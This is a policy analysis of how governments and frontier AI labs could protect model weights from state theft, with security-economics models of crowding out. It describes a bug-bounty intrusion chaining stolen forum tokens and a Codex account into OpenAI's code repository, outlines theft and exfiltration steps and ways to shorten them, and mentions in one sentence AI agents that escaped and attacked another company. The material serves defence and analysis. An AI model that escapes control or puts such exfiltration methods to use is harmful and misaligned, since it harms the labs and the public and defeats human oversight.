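Governments have spent decades learning to protect equipment that an enemy might capture or get close to. Their methods include making a device hard to open without destroying its contents and stopping it from leaking information through its electrical and radio emissions. Chip companies could build these methods into AI hardware, but the American government has held some of them back because they are sensitive. Nevo proposes that agencies license or release what they can, and that CISA or CAISI take charge of test facilities where specialists try to break into AI hardware.

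The Commerce Department would trace components from the factory to the data centre, including the shipping routes where someone might tamper with them. A lab would struggle to do this itself because it may know little about its suppliers' suppliers. If the department found serious weaknesses, the government could publish lists of trusted suppliers, support domestic production or stockpile critical parts.

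Government-developed technology would save the labs research they could hardly do alone, but somebody still has to buy the result. Chip makers would have to change their designs, and a lab would have to replace its equipment or wait for the next generation. The lab's security spending could well rise, since nothing of this kind would be available to buy without the government's technology.

Governments could save companies the most by supplying buildings. Nevo writes that no existing site can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority operation by a leading state, and that one is unlikely to be built without government support. The proposal starts with a feasibility study and small pilot sites. The government would then own full-scale data centres and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.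 If the government paid for all this, a lab might not need to build its own SL5 site.

The pilots could run models but not carry out the main stage of training. Nevo suggests moving a model into them if it turns out, after training, to need exceptional protection. By then, a thief could already have taken the weights, or copies saved earlier in training, from the lab's ordinary data centre. That data centre therefore has to be secure enough to protect a model until somebody recognises how dangerous it is.

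So far, the government's secure computing is mainly for its own use. In June, the White House asked officials for a plan within 90 days to give national security agencies enough computing power, including new high-security sites. The Energy Department's laboratories already run frontier models on classified systems, according to Horizon. Those systems protect the copies the government uses, but the original weights stay with the companies.

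### Research that is too costly for one firm

The labs share many security problems. They would waste money by each paying to solve these problems separately, and nobody would solve them if each lab waited for the others. Government research can avoid both outcomes. The AI policy think tank IAPS (2025) named model security among the fields where federal work can fill gaps that private companies overlook.

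Software is a good example, because a leading lab may depend on billions of lines of code. DARPA already has a programme to translate code from C into Rust, a safer language. Small mistakes in C can let an attacker take control of a machine. Nevo proposes extending this work to AI systems, and having DARPA develop methods that engineers with no special training could use to prove mathematically that a program behaves as intended. CSET suggests research on secure interfaces for models used by large numbers of the public, which could produce free designs that any lab could adopt.

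Government-funded research is the clearest case of public money replacing private money, at least for the research itself. A lab that was going to develop a secure interface can use the government's design instead. But Nevo asks that new hardware reach at least level 5 on engineers' nine-step scale of technological readiness. At that level, a component has worked in realistic conditions but still needs a lot of engineering before a company can depend on it. Labs then have to fit it into systems that change every few weeks. Public research also gives labs access to new defences they would never have paid to invent, so their spending on installation may rise.

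### Punishing the thieves

Only the state can imprison a thief, freeze a foreign company's assets or retaliate against another government. The Economic Espionage Act allows up to 15 years in prison for a person who steals trade secrets to benefit a foreign state. Federal prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI secrets in 2024. A law enacted in January 2023 also provides for sanctions on foreigners who commit significant thefts of American trade secrets.

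Prosecution works best against people who can be arrested. It may well deter an engineer in California with a family and a mortgage, but an intelligence officer in China loses little more than the ability to travel safely to countries that would extradite them to the United States. The government can sanction a Chinese company for using a stolen model if it can prove that the company is using it. Even the legal basis for acting against distillation is uncertain, as Lohn told the US commission on China.

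Efforts to deter states from hacking have a mixed record. In September 2015, after the United States had threatened sanctions, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal commercial secrets. Intrusions by Chinese groups fell around that time, but the decline had apparently begun before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. A model that could decide a military competition would be worth far more than the commercial secrets of 2015, so the threat of sanctions would probably do less to deter its theft.

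Punishment also depends on the victim's security. Under American law, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company that left its security to the government could therefore weaken the case against anyone who stole its secrets. Investigators also need the company's logs to establish what happened, and the government needs good evidence before it retaliates against a foreign power.

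### What the labs have received so far

The current American effort grew out of the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the think tank CNAS (2025) reproduced with comments. The plan recommended that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders. It also called for technical standards for high-security data centres and a centre to share warnings about AI security. Eleven months later, NSPM-11 turned the first recommendation into an instruction with named agencies and a deadline. The memorandum's computing plan also addresses part of the recommendation on data centres. On sharing warnings, Executive Order 14409 put the Treasury in charge of a clearing house that helps AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure find and fix software flaws. This protects software users in general,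 with the labs mostly helping to provide that protection.

The US Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), introduced by members of both parties in June, would have required the NSA to write an "AI security playbook". Two senators introduced a companion bill in November, FedScoop reported. A version of the idea became law on December 18, 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) doesn't use the word "playbook", but it requires the NSA to develop guidance for defending AI against theft by hostile states. The agency must identify the weak points of advanced AI systems, the parts of the supply chain that would most help a foreign rival, and ways to detect attacks and recover from them.

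The section requires the NSA to give advice, but it sets no deadline for labs to carry out that advice and provides no money for them to do so. The NSA may work with companies that volunteer, and may lend them computing power. Its director can share the guidance in classified form with whichever companies seem appropriate, so some labs could have it without the public knowing. Good guidance would save each lab some of the work of deciding what to build. It would also give the lab's board a list of expensive security measures that the company has not yet taken.

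Capacity may limit the help more than the law does. Horizon credits the NSA with one of the government's deepest pools of technical talent in cybersecurity, but the NSA unit responsible for the partnerships also helps to evaluate models and advises on using commercial AI in the most highly classified systems. CISA, which Nevo would have screen AI staff, had lost about a third of its workforce in the year to mid-2026 and was on its third acting director. CAISI's role was uncertain, and NSPM-11 did not mention the Commerce Department, of which it is part. Horizon recruits experts for government, so it has a reason to emphasise the shortage, but the losses at CISA are clear evidence of one. An October 2026 press release by the NSA (2026) refers to its own "Super Intelligence Security Center" and to a Commerce Department "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence",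 apparently new names for the NSA unit and CAISI.

Britain has a direct interest in the question because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The British government's best-documented help to the labs is AISI's testing, which also covers American companies. For protection against theft, a British company can turn to the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ (the British counterpart of the NSA), and the National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5 (the domestic security service). Both publish advice for technology firms on matters such as securing networks and spotting approaches by foreign spies. Britain does not appear to have a public equivalent of the partnerships in NSPM-11, which offer staff vetting and joint research. The American offer is therefore broader on paper, but AISI has a longer public record of useful work inside a lab's systems.

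## The safeguards a company has to build and run itself

Even if the labs received everything on the White House's list, their own engineers would still run the systems that a thief has to get through. In July 2026, three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron got through such systems at OpenAI while working under its bug bounty programme. They needed less than 72 hours to get from a bug in the company's community forum to its main internal code repository. According to *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026), they used Anthropic's Claude models to combine two flaws and take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One employee's account on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, then gave them access to the repository.

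An outside firm, Discourse, hosted the forum. A flaw in how its software handled images let the researchers collect login tokens, strings of characters that prove a user has already signed in. To their surprise, the tokens also worked on ChatGPT. 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛* relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the repository holds closely guarded methods for making models faster and better, but no weights. The researchers proposed one harmless change to the code to prove they had got in, then stopped. OpenAI paid them $6,500. It also moved a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work, partly because some of its AI agents had escaped and attacked another company two weeks earlier.

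An intelligence agency might have warned OpenAI that hackers were interested in its forum. But only OpenAI could decide whether ChatGPT should accept the forum's tokens and how much code an employee's programming agent could open.

### From a stolen login to stolen weights

To steal a model, an intruder in the same position would have had to get from the code repository to the servers that hold the weights, read the weights there and send out a copy. Each step should run into a different safeguard:

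| The thief's next step | Safeguard | Who runs it | What a government can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs in with a stolen login | Physical login keys; tokens that expire quickly and work on only one service | The company and its suppliers | Warnings about the hackers |
| Searches internal code, messages and documents | Separate stores for separate projects; access only for people who need it | The company | Advice; staged attacks |
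| Reaches the servers that hold the weights | Very few accounts; approval by two people; approved programs only | The company | Help with vetting the people who keep their access |
| Tries to read the weights | Chips that decrypt the weights only inside themselves | The company, using features that the chip maker has built in | Research; technology against tampering |
| Sends out a copy | Outbound transfer limit; alarms | The company or the data centre's owner | An investigation and punishment afterwards |

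An agency could station its own people in the company's control room, but they would need detailed knowledge of the lab's work and the power to interrupt it. If an alarm goes off during a large training run, shutting down the machines might stop a theft, or it might waste a lot of expensive computing time because a researcher tried something unusual. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, the think tank Foundation for American Innovation's study of gaps in the existing rules, notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates such decisions, and that monitoring methods which work on ordinary company networks may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI data centre.

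In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes that the company is designing systems in which several independent controls would have to fail at once before anything catastrophic happened. The July break-in shows how hard it is to keep controls independent. One token got past both the forum login and the ChatGPT login, which had looked like separate barriers.

### Fewer people, programs and copies

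Researchers can do much of their work, such as querying a model or starting a training job, through an interface that doesn't expose the weights, which leaves the lab with far fewer accounts to monitor.

The company also needs to limit which programs can run next to the weights, because an intruder who can run any program there can copy the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only code the company has tested and signed. Researchers are used to typing in new code and running it immediately, but they could not do that in an enclave.

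A lab also accumulates extra copies of its weights, because it regularly saves the model during a long training run so that it can resume after a fault. Each of these checkpoints is a complete, portable copy, and the Foundation for American Innovation finds that existing standards do not adequately control access to them. Nevo also lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as one way around a security system. An outside agency could tell a lab to find and delete such copies, but the lab's own staff would have to know where to look.

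A lab also has to divide up its research secrets. Many software companies keep all their code in one repository to make it easier to work across projects, but then a single stolen account may reveal a lot. AI programming agents add to the risk, since employees often give them broad and lasting access. A lab can split its code into separate repositories and give agents read-only access to some files. It also has to decide which secrets are worth this effort, and it needs its researchers for that because they know which of the many small tricks they tried made a training run succeed.

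Suppliers can undermine all these safeguards, as happened at OpenAI through Discourse's software. A lab chooses its suppliers, writes their contracts and decides what to connect them to. The SL5 draft calls for a lab to list all its suppliers by how critical they are, extend its security requirements to their subcontractors, and test a sample of its AI chips before accepting a delivery.

Training data also counts as a supply, because an attacker can plant text in it that makes a model misbehave. Under the draft, a lab would quarantine all outside data until it passed screening. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening does not work well enough against sophisticated attackers.

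### What a transfer limit can and cannot do

The weights of a large model take a long time to send through a low-bandwidth connection. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), each stored in two bytes, so the whole file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could send it out in about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but would need about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. If the company capped the connection at the slower speed and could spot any unexplained traffic above 1 percent of that cap, a thief who wanted to stay hidden would need about five years.

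The limit applies only to outgoing data, so training data can still come in at full speed. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it works even if the company never notices an intruder. A limit enforced by software is weaker, because an intruder who controls the right machine can switch it off.

Thieves can cut the 18.5 days to less than five by rounding each parameter to half a byte, which makes the file four times smaller but usually lowers the model's quality somewhat. If they have got into several data centres with copies of the same model, they could also save time by taking a different part from each.

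A transfer limit does not protect research secrets short enough to fit under it. It also does not stop an employee from carrying out a storage drive, or an intruder from using or corrupting the model where it is stored. Nor does it prevent distillation, which trains another model on the first one's answers, because the company sends those answers to users as part of its normal service.

The limit also hinders legitimate work. Some labs want to train one model across several sites, which requires exchanging huge amounts of data between them. The SL5 draft would confine each enclave to one building, and any transfer above the limit would travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across sites infeasible. They mention a speculative workaround in which couriers would carry the drives between sites every day.

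### Chips that keep the weights encrypted

A lab can easily encrypt weights on a disk, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. On an ordinary server, an intruder who controls the machine can then read them. Trusted hardware moves the decryption inside the AI chip. The chip first uses a secret key built in at the factory to prove that it is genuine and running approved software. It then receives the encrypted weights, decrypts them internally, and encrypts anything sensitive it sends out, so the weights are never readable elsewhere on the server.

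Current chips do only part of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the server's main processor for some of these functions, and makers of commercial chips don't claim to protect against physical attacks on the hardware. Also, an intruder who can run only approved operations may still be able to combine them in an order that leaks the weights. To prevent that, the lab has to check which sequences are safe for its own models, and check again when its methods change.

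Many specialists think the effort is worthwhile. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields to rank possible work on AI security. The participants ranked this kind of hardware fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. They ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage first and partnerships between governments and labs sixth, so they evidently favored both public and private effort. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to labs and governments.

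### Watching staff and paying customers

A company has to keep watching its employees after it hires them, even if the state has helped to vet them. The SL5 draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. People at the lower levels would get a new background check every 18 months, and those at the top every 13 months. Staff with more access would have to report foreign contacts and give notice of travel, and those who look after model weights would face restrictions even after leaving.

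Most of the warning signs are in the company's own records. A researcher who downloads 400 documents may be stealing them or starting a new project, and a manager can usually find out which by asking. Anthropic aims to have AI-searched logs of its development work in place by January 1, 2027. The logs should help it spot suspicious behaviour by its models as well as its employees, because the models increasingly do the same work and could cause the same damage.

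*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited from the American intelligence services, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA. These recruits know how foreign spies work, but hiring them raises the labs' security spending.

To detect distillation, a company has to watch its customers. A single question from a distiller may look like anyone else's, so the company has to look for patterns, such as hundreds of new accounts that ask similar questions around the clock. It can then block the accounts, slow them down or show them less of the model's reasoning. Showing less reasoning matters because distillers want to learn how a model reasons as well as what it answers, as Townsend (2026) explains in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*.

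Anthropic already works this way against customers who use its models for hacking. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which the company stopped the activity itself, improved its safeguards, and shared what it had learned with the authorities where appropriate. To detect this misuse itself, a government agency would have to read the conversations of millions of customers, many of whom would presumably object.

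A company cannot detect some kinds of distillation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that it is much harder to prevent a rival from buying conversations other people have had with a model. In those cases, the company sees only a normal customer. The government could probably do more than the company here, for example by outlawing the trade in such conversations.

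### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group that Thiergart co-leads, wrote the SL5 draft, dated March 2026. About 100 people take part in the group's technical work, including government specialists and security engineers from frontier labs. The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but this does not mean that they endorse it.

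Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. To stop such an attacker, they would develop models on a network with no outside connections and put the weight enclaves in a further isolated zone inside it. The machines would be in windowless rooms with shielding against radio emissions and double doors that let in one person at a time. Two authorised people would always have to be present. The enclaves would need special shielded racks and chips with all the protections described above.

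This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare. It is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and to let a lab switch it on within six months of deciding to. A lab would therefore pay early for the right buildings and chips, but its researchers could work normally until the danger justified the stricter rules. This partly answers the argument that heavy spending now is premature, since much of the disruption to research would come later.

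The draft names several points where private means may fall short:

- **Vetting.** Its staff checks are meant to be the best a private company can do, and the authors doubt that this is enough. Labs may need classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.
- **Encryption between sites.** Government bodies and their contractors can buy network equipment certified by the NSA to a higher standard than the equipment available to other companies.
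- **Chip manufacturing.** A government programme of trusted chip factories could supply some components, but a private company can use it only through a government contract.
- **Inspection.** The company's own security chief would certify its secure rooms. The authors ask whether that offers meaningful assurance compared with government certification.

In each case the lab would still have to build and run the system, while the government would check it or supply a better part for it.

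### Why the work cannot start when the state decides to help

Chips have the least flexible schedule. A chip maker has to include security features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues write that such features take years to develop, so a lab must ask for them while the maker is still planning the chip. If the government decided in 2028 to pay for the best available protection, it could not add a missing feature to the hundreds of thousands of chips the lab had already installed.

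Shielding a building is not much easier, because the barrier has to be continuous through the walls, floor and ceiling, and builders have to seal every opening for power and cooling. Adding shielding after a data centre opens could mean moving out the machines and stopping the work. Extra money can shorten construction, but only once there is a suitable site, a design and enough electricity.

Changing how a lab's staff work may take as long as changing its hardware. Researchers would have to learn which tasks require the model weights, and engineers would have to rebuild tools that depend on an internet connection. A government agency can write the rules, but it cannot give staff a year of practice in following them.

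RAND wrote in 2024 that adequate security might require investments "starting today". The SL5 Task Force says on its project page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that at the current pace SL5 will probably not arrive before AI can automate AI research. Anthropic thinks such automation is plausible as soon as early 2027, about a year before the earliest date in the draft.

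### Whether SL5 is practical for a model on sale

Many people doubt that a company could run a popular commercial model at SL5. In an online exchange, jesse__ called the attempt "an unwinnable game" because attackers can always learn from a model's answers. Luiscosio, a member of the task force, replied that this was one reason to stop assuming that customers would always have unrestricted access. The task force was trying out gateways that would let only a small amount of data through. Such restricted access might suit a few carefully chosen users, but the product would be very different from what the labs sell today.

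Simple arithmetic supports the sceptics. A service that sends out a billion answers a day, each about 1,000 tokens long, would transmit 4 terabytes a day at roughly four bytes per token. That is twice the size of the model in the earlier example, so a transfer limit loose enough for this traffic would let a thief take the weights in half a day. The company could spread the service over 100 sites, each with a limit of 40 gigabytes a day, and a thief at one site would then need 50 days. But the company would have to guard 100 sites instead of one. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary.

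The draft is mainly meant for a different situation, in which a lab is close to automating AI research. It predicts that by then, more of the best models' value will come from use inside the company and less from customers. A lab could keep its strongest model on an isolated network and sell a weaker one. But this works only if the two models have different weights, and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights.

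The sceptics are probably right about models in wide commercial use, at least for the next few years. That makes the lower security levels more important, because they are the only protection such models can have, and the labs still have work to do on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a December 4 Financial Times report that outside reviews placed both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs' spending on security does not match what they say about the risks.

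Companies can do almost everything SL3 requires themselves, so waiting for the state cannot explain a shortfall there. Government experts are helping to describe good practice. The agenda for a workshop held by NIST (2026), the American standards agency, lists a talk on a RAND standard for SL3. In July, NIST also published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which examines threats and security gaps in AI data centres, and asked for comments by late September. A lab still has to assign engineers to carry out such advice.

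### Anthropic's experiments with stricter security

Anthropic has published more than its competitors about its research into what extreme security would involve. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records seven possible research projects that the company listed in February 2026, including a small mock-up of a highly secure research environment, a study of encrypted computing throughout a model's development, a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk jobs, and a trial in which nobody would handle raw weights. By April it had chosen the mock-up and a project not on the list, a way to prove that a given answer came from a given set of weights.

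On October 19, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had broadly achieved both goals. It had listed the controls a highly secure environment would need and had begun adding them to its working systems. The second project produced a prototype that checks answers from models in normal service, which would help reveal whether an intruder had secretly altered or replaced a model. As part of this work, Anthropic began signing all the text its models send through its internal systems. It has so far caught one rare and harmless error using these signatures.

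The company also added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the basic software on its servers, because it is starting to build its own data centres. The other ideas from February are not among its current public goals, although it may be pursuing some of them privately. The roadmap gives no figure for how much productivity Anthropic lost in its isolated prototypes. That figure would help other labs, and any government considering paying for SL5, judge whether researchers could work that way every day.

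## How the prospect of government help changes company spending

How many of these safeguards a lab pays for may depend on what it expects the government to do. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how much a company should spend to protect information if it cares only about its own money. The model does not include the government, but it is easy to add.

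### What a company spends without any help

In Gordon and Loeb's model, there is some chance that a thief will try to steal the information, and a successful theft would cost the company a certain amount. Multiplying the two gives L, the amount at stake. The company can't change L, but it can spend z dollars to make an attempt less likely to succeed. Each dollar buys a little less protection than the one before. The company should keep spending until the last dollar lowers its expected loss by exactly one dollar, because after that it would pay more than it saved. If P is the chance of theft and P_z is the change in P from spending one more dollar, the rule is

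−P_z · L = 1

P_z is negative, because spending lowers the risk, so the minus sign makes the left side positive.

A company that follows this rule will always leave some risk. For two broad families of formulas relating security spending to the chance of a breach, Gordon and Loeb showed that the best amount to spend is at most about 37 percent of the loss the company would expect with no extra spending, and usually much less. A lab that stops well short of perfect security may therefore be making a sensible business decision.

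The model also partly supports the view that spending against state attackers is wasted. In one of the two families, very vulnerable information costs so much to protect that the company should not try. Gordon and Loeb give an example with $400,000 at stake, where spending pays only if the initial chance of a breach is between roughly 10 and 70 percent. A company that started at 80 percent should spend nothing, but if the government lowered the starting chance to 50 percent, the company should spend about $47,000. Government help can therefore lead a company to start spending on a problem it had considered hopeless.

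Gordon and Loeb say their model is not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. It assumes a company is indifferent to risk, which is unrealistic when a single loss could ruin the company. The model can't be used to decide how well a country should guard a frontier AI model, but it is still a reasonable guide to the level of protection a company would choose for itself.

That choice ignores external costs, the harm a theft does to people other than the company robbed. The White House Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that such costs can lead even companies acting rationally to invest too little in security. *Hezah! Ransomware*, by Jardine, Leverett and Geer, puts data breaches among the attacks whose costs fall largely on others, so even a company that has suffered one should have little reason to invest more.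 Theft of model weights fits this description fairly well, since the lab still has its own copy and can go on selling access to it. The public may never learn of the theft, as Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. In that case, the company may lose nothing.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a theft would cost the lab $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. With no extra spending, the chance of theft is 50 percent, and each extra $100 million the lab spends removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk, so spending z leaves a risk of 0.5 · exp(−z / $100 million). For its own finances, the lab does best by spending about $391 million, which leaves a 1 percent chance of theft. If it counted everyone's losses, it would spend about $621 million and cut the chance to 0.1 percent. The additional $230 million would prevent $900 million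 of expected losses, but only $90 million of those would be the lab's own.

A lab can underspend badly on security without expecting any help from the government, so low spending alone is not evidence that its managers expect help.

### When help replaces spending and when it encourages it

Now let the chance of theft depend on the government's help, g, as well as the company's spending, so that P becomes P(z,g). The company wants the lowest possible total of its spending and its expected loss, z + P(z,g) · L. If the help increases slightly, the company's best spending changes by

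dz/dg = −P_zg / P_zz

Here dz/dg is the change in company spending for each small increase in help. P_zz measures how quickly the returns to the company's own spending diminish, and it is positive because each dollar achieves less than the last. The sign of dz/dg therefore depends on P_zg, which measures how help changes the effect of the company's next dollar. If help makes that dollar less useful, P_zg is positive and the company cuts its spending, which is called crowding out. The help is then a substitute. If help makes the dollar more useful, P_zg is negative and the company spends more, so the help is a complement.

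The same invented lab can illustrate both cases. Let a be the chance that a thief gets past the company's defences, given by the formula above, and let b be the chance that the thief gets past the state's.

| How the defences combine | State's part (b) | Company's best spending | Company's part (a) | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thief must beat both | 100% (no help) | $391 million | 1% | 1% |
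| The thief must beat both | 20% | $230 million | 5% | 1% |
| Company and state guard separate routes | 40% | $340 million | 1.7% | 41% |
| Company and state guard separate routes | 5% | $386 million | 1.1% | 6% |

If the thief must beat both defences, the chance of theft is a · b. The state might, for example, intercept hackers before they reach the lab's network. When it stops four out of five, the lab saves $161 million by relaxing its own defences, and the chance of theft stays at 1 percent. The lab's shareholders benefit, but the people who would suffer from a theft are no safer. If the lab had kept spending $391 million, the risk would have fallen to 0.2 percent. In this example, more help doesn't reduce the risk until the state stops 98 percent of thieves on its own and the lab has no reason to spend anything extra.

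The cancellation is exact only because the formula is exponential. Under Gordon and Loeb's other family of formulas, crowding out cancels only part of the help. For example, if the company's part is 0.5 / (1 + z / $2 million), the same help cuts the lab's spending from about $98 million to $43 million, and the chance of theft falls from 1 percent to about 0.45 percent. Nobody knows which curve, if either, describes a real lab.

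If the company and the state guard separate routes, the chance of theft is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the chances of theft through each route. For example, the state might be the only one able to detect an agent with a false identity, while only the company can secure its own network. When the state removes most of the risk on its route, the company raises its spending by $46 million, from $340 million, because a thief is less likely to bypass its defenses by using the other route. Most of the improvement still comes from the state, since the risk would have been about 6.6 percent instead of 6 percent had the company not spent more.

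These are the best choices for a lab that knows what help it will get, but in practice it has to guess. A wrong guess matters far more in the first case. If a lab spends $230 million because it expects help that never comes, its chance of theft is 5 percent, five times what it would have accepted had it expected no help. In the second case, a lab that spends $386 million because it wrongly expects help is slightly safer than if it had expected none. Promises of help are therefore dangerous mainly when the government offers to do something the lab would otherwise do itself.

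### Evidence from police, burglar alarms and insurance

No published study appears to have measured whether government help with cybersecurity makes companies spend less of their own money. Stanford Economic Review's *Cybersecurity as a Public Good* (2025) claims that subsidies would not crowd out private spending because they would bring investment where there has been too little. The commentary calls its economic logic "airtight" but does not test it. The closest evidence comes from research on ordinary crime, where economists have long asked whether people take fewer precautions when they have more police.

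Clotfelter (1977), in *Public Services, Private Substitutes, and the Demand for Protection against Crime*, was among the first to analyse the best mix of police and private protection, assuming that police are a substitute for private protection. Goldberg (1977), in *Public and Private Protection*, tested this assumption on 2,413 American firms from a 1968 government survey of crime against business. Goldberg compared firms in states that spent different amounts on police per person, controlling for the local crime rate. Where police spending was higher, firms were more likely to have a burglar alarm that sounded on the premises and less likely to keep a gun. They were also less likely to employ a guard, once Goldberg controlled for firm size. Police spending had no clear effect on the use of special locks and window bars.

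An armed shopkeeper does some of the work of a police officer, but an alarm is of little use if nobody responds to it. Police ignored an alarm during the 2015 burglary of a vault in Hatton Garden, London's jewellery district, according to *Private Protection and Public Policing* (Hickey, Mongrain et al., 2015). A lab's monitoring of its own network is likewise more valuable when investigators can pursue an intruder beyond that network.

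Goldberg's comparison may not isolate the effect of police spending, because states that spend more on police may differ in other ways and firms can choose where to open. The survey recorded only whether a firm had an alarm or a guard, not how much it spent. Burglars in 1968 also had little in common with an intelligence service that can spend years on one target. The study is good evidence that public protection can affect different precautions in opposite directions, but it can't show how large the effects would be at a frontier AI company.

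According to Hickey and colleagues, Philipson and Posner found in 1996 that the share of homes with burglar alarms dropped significantly when public efforts against crime improved. This result and Goldberg's earlier one seem to conflict, but they can both be right because Goldberg held crime constant, which isolates how useful an alarm is at a given level of danger. Better policing also reduces crime, and people who feel safer buy fewer alarms of every kind. Hickey and colleagues therefore distinguish "gross" complements, which make private protection more useful at a given crime rate, from "net" complements, which increase private protection even after crime has fallen.

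Government help that discourages thieves can reduce a lab's best level of security spending. Suppose that in the example with separate routes, the state closes most of its route and also halves the number of attempts by threatening sanctions. The amount at stake for the lab falls by half, and its best spending falls from $340 million to about $317 million, even though the help makes each dollar more effective at stopping an attempt. The country is still safer because there are fewer attempts and most of them fail.

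*Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* (Lakdawalla and Zanjani, 2002) argues that owners of potential terrorist targets may spend too much on protection. In its theoretical model, terrorists with fixed resources choose among several targets, so protecting one diverts them to another. Owners ignore the danger this creates for others. The paper therefore counts it as an advantage that subsidised insurance leads owners to protect themselves less. It also finds that public protection can either raise or lower private protection, depending on whether it makes private measures more or less productive.

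Their conclusion about insurance does not apply well to the labs, because a theft harms many people besides the owner. But thieves may well move from one lab to another. Baksy and Caratelli (2026) make a related assumption in *Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium*, where hackers weigh the larger prize at a bigger firm against its stronger defences. If two labs have equally good models, one lab's new safeguards might therefore protect its own business while doing little for the country. This is less of a problem when one lab is clearly ahead, since a thief who turns to another lab gets a worse model. The risk that thieves will switch targets is a good reason to help or regulate the leading labs together.

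Protection that thieves can't see can have the opposite effect. LoJack is a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Hickey and colleagues cite research in which the police recovered 95 percent of stolen cars fitted with it. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, so stealing any car became less attractive. A lab that hides alarms among its files might likewise make spies more cautious at other labs. But the lab would pay for all the alarms and get only part of the benefit, so it would probably install too few.

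Insurance could affect how much a lab spends on security. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams, 2017) examines the hope that insurers will collect information about attacks and advise customers on how much security to buy. Insurers can give customers a reason to follow this advice by charging careless ones more. Lakdawalla and Zanjani show that a subsidy can weaken this incentive, because if the government pays half of each premium, the customer keeps only half of any discount for being careful. A fixed contribution does not have this effect. Private insurers would also ignore most of the external cost of a theft, such as the harm a thief does with the model, because they care only about the losses they have agreed to cover.

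*Does Government Spending Crowd Out R&D Investment?* (Ngo and Stanfield, 2020) found that when federal spending rose, companies that depended on government business spent more on research, but other companies in the same industry spent less. The cuts were larger than the increases, so the industry's total research spending fell. Managers at the other companies apparently cut research to make their profits look better next to their rivals'. Security is a different kind of spending from research, and these were mostly ordinary companies with profits to manage. Still, a lab left out of a government partnership might be tempted to cut costs that customers can't see, such as security.

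### Why competition matters more than the security budget

The model treats security as something a lab buys with money. Brundage argues that slower research and later products burden an AI company more than the spending does. In Brundage's view, no leading company is more than a few months ahead in the main contest, so a measure that slowed research by half, or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a competitor, would be untenable. Companies therefore tighten security gradually and do as much as they think they can bear, which Brundage does not expect to be enough against the most capable states.

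Suppose each dollar the lab spends on security also costs it a dollar in delays. With no government help, its best direct spending falls from $391 million to about $322 million, and the chance of theft doubles to 2 percent, even though security equipment and staff cost the same as before. If all its rivals had to accept the same delays, the lab would be at less of a competitive disadvantage and would spend more on security. This is one reason an industry-wide rule might improve security more than a large grant to one company.

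Anthropic's experience suggests that a public target can also change a company's security spending. The employee who led the 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy has said, in a personal capacity, that the old version prompted a concerted effort to reach ASL-3, the company's third level of safeguards, and led Anthropic to build up its security capacity more aggressively. Much of this effort went into a few measures, especially outbound transfer limits. The employee considers those limits a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 required, and some thought it had to protect the weights from technically skilled colleagues who had authorised access to them.

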